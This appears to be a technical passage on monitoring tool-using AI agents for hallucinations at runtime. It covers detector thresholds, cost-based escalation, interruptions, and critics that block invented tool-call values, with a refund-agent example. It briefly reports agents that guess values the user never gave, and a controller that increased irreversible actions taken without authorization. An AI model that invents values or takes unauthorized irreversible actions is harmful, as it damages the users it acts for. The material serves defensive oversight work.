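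The naive rules and the separate results for each task expose shortcuts like the one in RAGTruth, but the shuffled-label control doesn't. Shuffling breaks the link between the task and the label along with every other link, so a detector that only recognizes JSON would drop to 0.5 and appear sound.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate is worth reporting because a higher AUC may bring little benefit at the threshold a developer would use. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced a linear probe with a small neural network and report that the AUC on long answers rose from 0.902 to 0.953, while recall at 10% false positives rose only from 68.9% to 70.2%. Their accuracy figures are identical to their AUC figures, so one of the two columns may be wrong, but the gain in recall is small either way.

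The false positive rate has to be set separately for claims from each source. Suppose the test contains 900 correct claims from the context and 100 correct claims from the weights, and the detector flags 50 of each. Its overall false positive rate is 10%, but it flags 5.6% of the claims from the context and 50% of the claims from the weights. The source labels can come from a context search and a closed-book test, with undecided claims in a separate group.

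The developer should also apply the old threshold to the new data and report the number of false alarms, since the shop may have no labelled examples for choosing a new threshold. Each group also needs enough errors to estimate recall precisely. If a detector catches 35 of 50 errors, its measured recall is 70%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%.

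## Acting on a detector's score while the agent runs

Even a detector that works on the shop's own data only produces a score for each step. The harness needs a score threshold for interrupting the agent and a rule for what happens next.

### False alarms in a 40-step task

Suppose a task takes 40 steps and two of them are faulty. A detector with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate would flag an average of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 faulty steps and 38 × 0.1 = 3.8 correct ones, so about 27% of its flags would be right. If its errors are independent, all 38 correct steps would pass with probability 0.9³⁸, or 1.8%, so almost every such task would be interrupted needlessly at least once.

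A stricter threshold lowers both the false positive rate and the recall. The last column below assumes that recall drops to 30% when the false positive rate drops to 1%. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026), a small judge model's recall fell from 70.8% to 28.3% between the same two settings.

| | 10% false positives | 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% | 30% (assumed) |
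| Faulty steps flagged, on average | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Correct steps flagged, on average | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| Precision | 27% | 61% |
| Chance of no false alarm in the task | 1.8% | 68% |
| Chance of missing both faulty steps | 9% | 49% |

The last two rows depend on errors being independent across steps, which is unlikely because the steps of one task share a topic, documents and wording. Correlated errors leave the averages and the precision unchanged but concentrate the false alarms in fewer tasks. In the extreme case, the looser detector would flag all 38 correct steps in one task out of ten and none in the other nine, so 90% of tasks would have no false alarm. Misses would also cluster, which could raise the chance of missing both faulty steps from 9% to as much as 30%.

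A developer can avoid the independence assumption by measuring false alarms over whole tasks. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, do this in three steps:

1. They collect runs that ended successfully, with a score for every step.
2. They record the most suspicious score in each run.
3. They set the threshold so that only the permitted share of these scores exceeds it, with a margin for the small sample.

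With the margin they use, a 10% limit on false alarms requires at least 49 successful runs. Their full method also replaces the latest score with a ratio based on all scores so far:

*M*ₜ = P(scores up to step *t* | failed run) / P(scores up to step *t* | successful run)

On HotpotQA, a simple rule stopped a run whenever a model estimated the run's chance of success at below 40%. The rule caught 84% of failing runs, but it also stopped 60% of successful ones, more than the 40% its threshold might suggest. *E-valuator*, set to stop at most 40% of successful runs, stopped 31% of them and caught 78% of failing runs. Its guarantee holds only while new runs resemble the calibration runs, so the shop would need to recalibrate after adding a tool.

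### Setting the threshold by cost

How strict the threshold should be depends on what a mistake costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, compare the expected cost of acting with the cost of asking a person. If *p* is the probability that the action is right, *c*(wrong) the cost of a wrong action and *c*(ask) the cost of an interruption, acting costs (1 − *p*) · *c*(wrong) on average. The agent should therefore act only if

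*p* ≥ 1 − *c*(ask) / *c*(wrong)

Suppose the shop adds a tool called `open_return`, which registers a return that staff can later cancel. A refund can't be recovered once the money has left. With invented costs, the two calls need very different thresholds:

| Call | Reversible? | Cost of asking | Cost of a wrong call | Act if *p* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `open_return("A-1047")` | Yes | $1 | $4 | 75% |
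| `issue_refund("A-1047", 48.00)` | No | $1 | $50 | 98% |

If both calls are 90% likely to be right, the harness should register the return and hold the refund. But a return registered by mistake costs $4 only if someone notices it in time. If the agent would issue a refund based on that return, the cost of the mistake has to include the refund.

The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that 90% of the calls rated at 90% are right. If the detector rates every call 10 points too high, the harness will issue refunds that are only 88% likely to be right. Each of these refunds costs $6 on average, to avoid asking a question that costs $1.

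Training on balanced data distorts the probabilities in the other direction. A detector calibrated on a set where half the steps are wrong may give a step a 90% chance of error, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 5% of the agent's real steps are wrong, the odds become 9 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.47, and the chance of error is about 32%.

Letting the agent's own model decide whether to act or escalate is risky. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models a prediction task and the accuracy of a simple rule for it, then asked whether to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini tended to act once the accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so only above 91%. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating raised its share of correct decisions only from 62.0% to 63.9%. When it could also reason at length, the share reached 78.8%. An ordinary program with a reliable probability can weigh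 acting against escalating without error.

### When an interruption makes things worse

The cost rule assumes a fixed penalty for each interruption, but an interruption can also make an agent abandon correct work. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict whether an agent would fail its task, and the critic reached an AUC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the last action and let the agent retry, or kept the action and added a warning.

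If *p* is now the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, *r* the share of those failures that interruptions rescue, and *d* the share of successes that they spoil, the success rate changes by

Δ = *p* · *r* − (1 − *p*) · *d*

Interruptions therefore help only if *p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

On HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64.0% without the critic to 38.5% at best with it. Qwen-3-8B's fell from 57.0% to 54.7% at best, and GLM-4.7's didn't improve. The critic did help Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. In a pilot with 50 tasks, interruptions turned about 12% of failures into successes and about 56% of successes into failures, so they would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed about 89% of the time, and in the full test its success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%.

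No threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 brought Qwen-3-8B back to its original success rate on HotpotQA. Interrupting at random, as often as the critic did, gave 49% success, compared with 51% for the critic, so most of the harm came from interrupting at all. Nearly all the harm occurred in the first two steps, when the agent was often already on the right track.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before turning interruptions on. Their critic predicted only that a task would fail, so a detector that identifies specific false claims might do less damage.

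### Matching the response to the source

An interruption is more likely to help if it gives the agent the information it was missing. How to interrupt therefore depends on where the claim came from and where the correct information is.

| Problem | Response | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread a document or tool result | Reread it | Shipping of $9.60 instead of $6.90 |
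| A recalled claim overrides a document | Read the document | A 90-day return period |
| A recalled public fact is doubtful | Look it up | The year UPS started |
| Only the user has the missing value | Ask the user | Which of two orders to refund |
| No available source has the answer | Abstain | When the customer's bank will clear the refund |
| The tool or argument doesn't exist | Block the call and return the tool list | `cancel_order("A-1047")` |

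The harness can check the last row first, because comparing a call with the tool definitions needs no detector. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* points out that ordinary permission systems skip this check, since they only decide what an agent may do with tools that exist.

For other claims, the harness can search the context. If it finds a relevant passage, it can show the agent that passage again beside the doubtful claim. If it finds nothing, the agent can look up a public fact or ask the user for a private one. Abstaining is a last resort because it also suppresses correct answers, as happened when Obeso and colleagues withheld every answer with a high probe score. When the doubt concerns an irreversible tool call, the harness should hold the call until the check is done or, as Healy and colleagues suggest, until the user confirms it.

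Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, measured how much the choice of response matters. They saved simulated tasks at 1,036 decision points and tried every permitted type of action from each: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. They scored each outcome as

utility = success − λ · interaction cost − η · critical error

where λ and η set the penalties, and a critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorization. Always searching came within 0.01 of the best fixed choice. Always asking scored 0.16 below it, and always making an irreversible change scored 0.21 below. Looking for information is therefore a sensible default in these tasks, although the labels are noisy. When they repeated the labelling three times, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points.

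They also trained a small model to choose among the four actions. When it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points, the task score fell by 0.071. When it handed control back after proposing the same type of action three times in a row, it overrode the agent at 23% of decision points, and the score rose by 0.034. Critical errors increased even when the score improved, so this controller would be a poor safeguard for refunds.

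### Telling the agent which value it made up

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh built a detector for values that the user never specified. The conversation is the ground truth, regardless of where the agent's guess came from. If a customer says "I want to fly to Sydney" and the agent books a flight for 26 March, the date is a hallucination even if it suits her.

They generated labelled examples with a simulated user:

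1. A language model plays a user who wants a particular tool call, such as a flight from Melbourne to Sydney on 26 March.
2. It keeps a hidden list with a 1 for each value it has revealed and a 0 for each value it hasn't. After "I want to fly to Sydney", only the destination has a 1.
3. When the agent writes a call, a program flags every value that still has a 0.
4. A text search and a judge model remove flags on values that the user stated in other words or implied.

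These labels matched human judgement 89% of the time, and one person corrected the labels in the test sets.

The detector, called the Latent Critic, is a LoRA adapter on the agent's own model. While the unchanged model writes a tool call, the adapter processes the same tokens and its output is ignored. After the call, the harness adds a trigger marker, and the adapter writes a short verdict: the call is fine, the tool is wrong, or a named value is ungrounded, as in "ungrounded: date". Training penalizes errors only in the marker and the verdict, so the adapter doesn't have to learn to write tool calls.

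With Qwen3-4B, the critic's AUC was 0.966 on tools it hadn't seen in training and 0.925 on ToolAlpaca, a separate set of tools and tasks. A linear probe scored 0.782 and 0.616 on the same two tests. With another model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, the critic dropped from 0.926 to 0.649 on ToolAlpaca, so it doesn't always transfer well. A plain text search scored 0.670 on the first set, because about half of the invented values appeared somewhere in the conversation.

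The harness can turn the verdict into a critique by blocking the call and returning an error that names the invented value. The agent reads this error like any other tool result and can ask the user. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh compared this message with a generic one, which said only that the harness had blocked a hallucination. The table shows the results for 500 tasks similar to the training data.

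| | No critic | Generic message | Specific message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed values that were correct | 49.7% | 66.1% | 69.8% |
| Required values that the agent executed | 54.8% | 41.9% | 54.4% |
| Tasks completed | 16.4% | 20.3% | 22.1% |
| Correct calls blocked | – | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Recovery after a block | – | 23.9% | 37.0% |

Both messages made the executed calls more accurate, but only the specific message did so without losing much useful work. The same critic triggered both, so the difference in wrongly blocked calls must come from what the agent did after a block. On ToolAlpaca, recovery rose from 20.0% to 29.3%, but the agent completed only about 2% of tasks in every condition.

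Even with the specific message, the agent failed to recover in 63% of cases. One agent, blocked from setting an alarm for an invented time of 06:00, tried 07:00 instead. Another asked for the date and time of a meeting but guessed the duration again. The message identified the problem but included no instruction to ask the user. Adding one might help.

This agent failed 84% of its tasks without the critic, and under Vasudev and colleagues' rule, interruptions are most likely to help when an agent fails this often. A more capable agent might benefit less. In their own tests, more detailed feedback raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

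### What each check costs

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh also timed three of their detectors on one consumer graphics card. The last column multiplies the time by 40 tool calls.

| Detector, with Qwen3-4B as the agent | Recall at 10% false positives | Recall at 1% | Added time per call | Over 40 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Critic | 97.2% | 38.7% | 58 ms | 2.3 seconds |
| Linear probe | 41.5% | 3.8% | Not reported | – |
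| Fine-tuned 4B judge | 70.8% | 28.3% | 884 ms | 35 seconds |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 32.1% | 4.7% | Over 12 seconds | Over 8 minutes |

On faster serving software, the critic added less than 10 ms, and a linear probe should take less time than that. Repeated sampling was the slowest method, and it was weak here because the model tended to produce the same invented value each time. A larger commercial judge would run at a different speed and have a price per token.

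The cost of outside search is harder to compare because it depends on the provider and the number of queries. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), GPT-5.5's tool calls for a whole task cost $0.94 in one setup and $5.80 in another. Four of the seven models tested made redundant calls and did worse with search. Obeso and colleagues paid about $0.70 per long answer to have Claude look up every name, date and citation, which would be expensive for a routine refund.

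The time engineers spend checking an agent's reasoning also costs money. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this time has become known as the "verification tax". It also covers a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals by the software company Splunk, in which 85% of respondents considered it important to see when a model invents an answer, but only 58% said they could reliably catch it.

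A harness can save money by running a cheap detector on every step and a more expensive one only on the flagged steps. *HALT* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which a probe lets through queries with high confidence and sends uncertain ones to stronger checks. In the 40-step task, the looser detector flags 5.2 steps on average, so the 4B judge would need about 5 seconds instead of 35. The judge can't catch the 30% of faulty steps that the cheap detector misses, so the first threshold should be fairly loose, and irreversible calls should go to the judge whatever their score.
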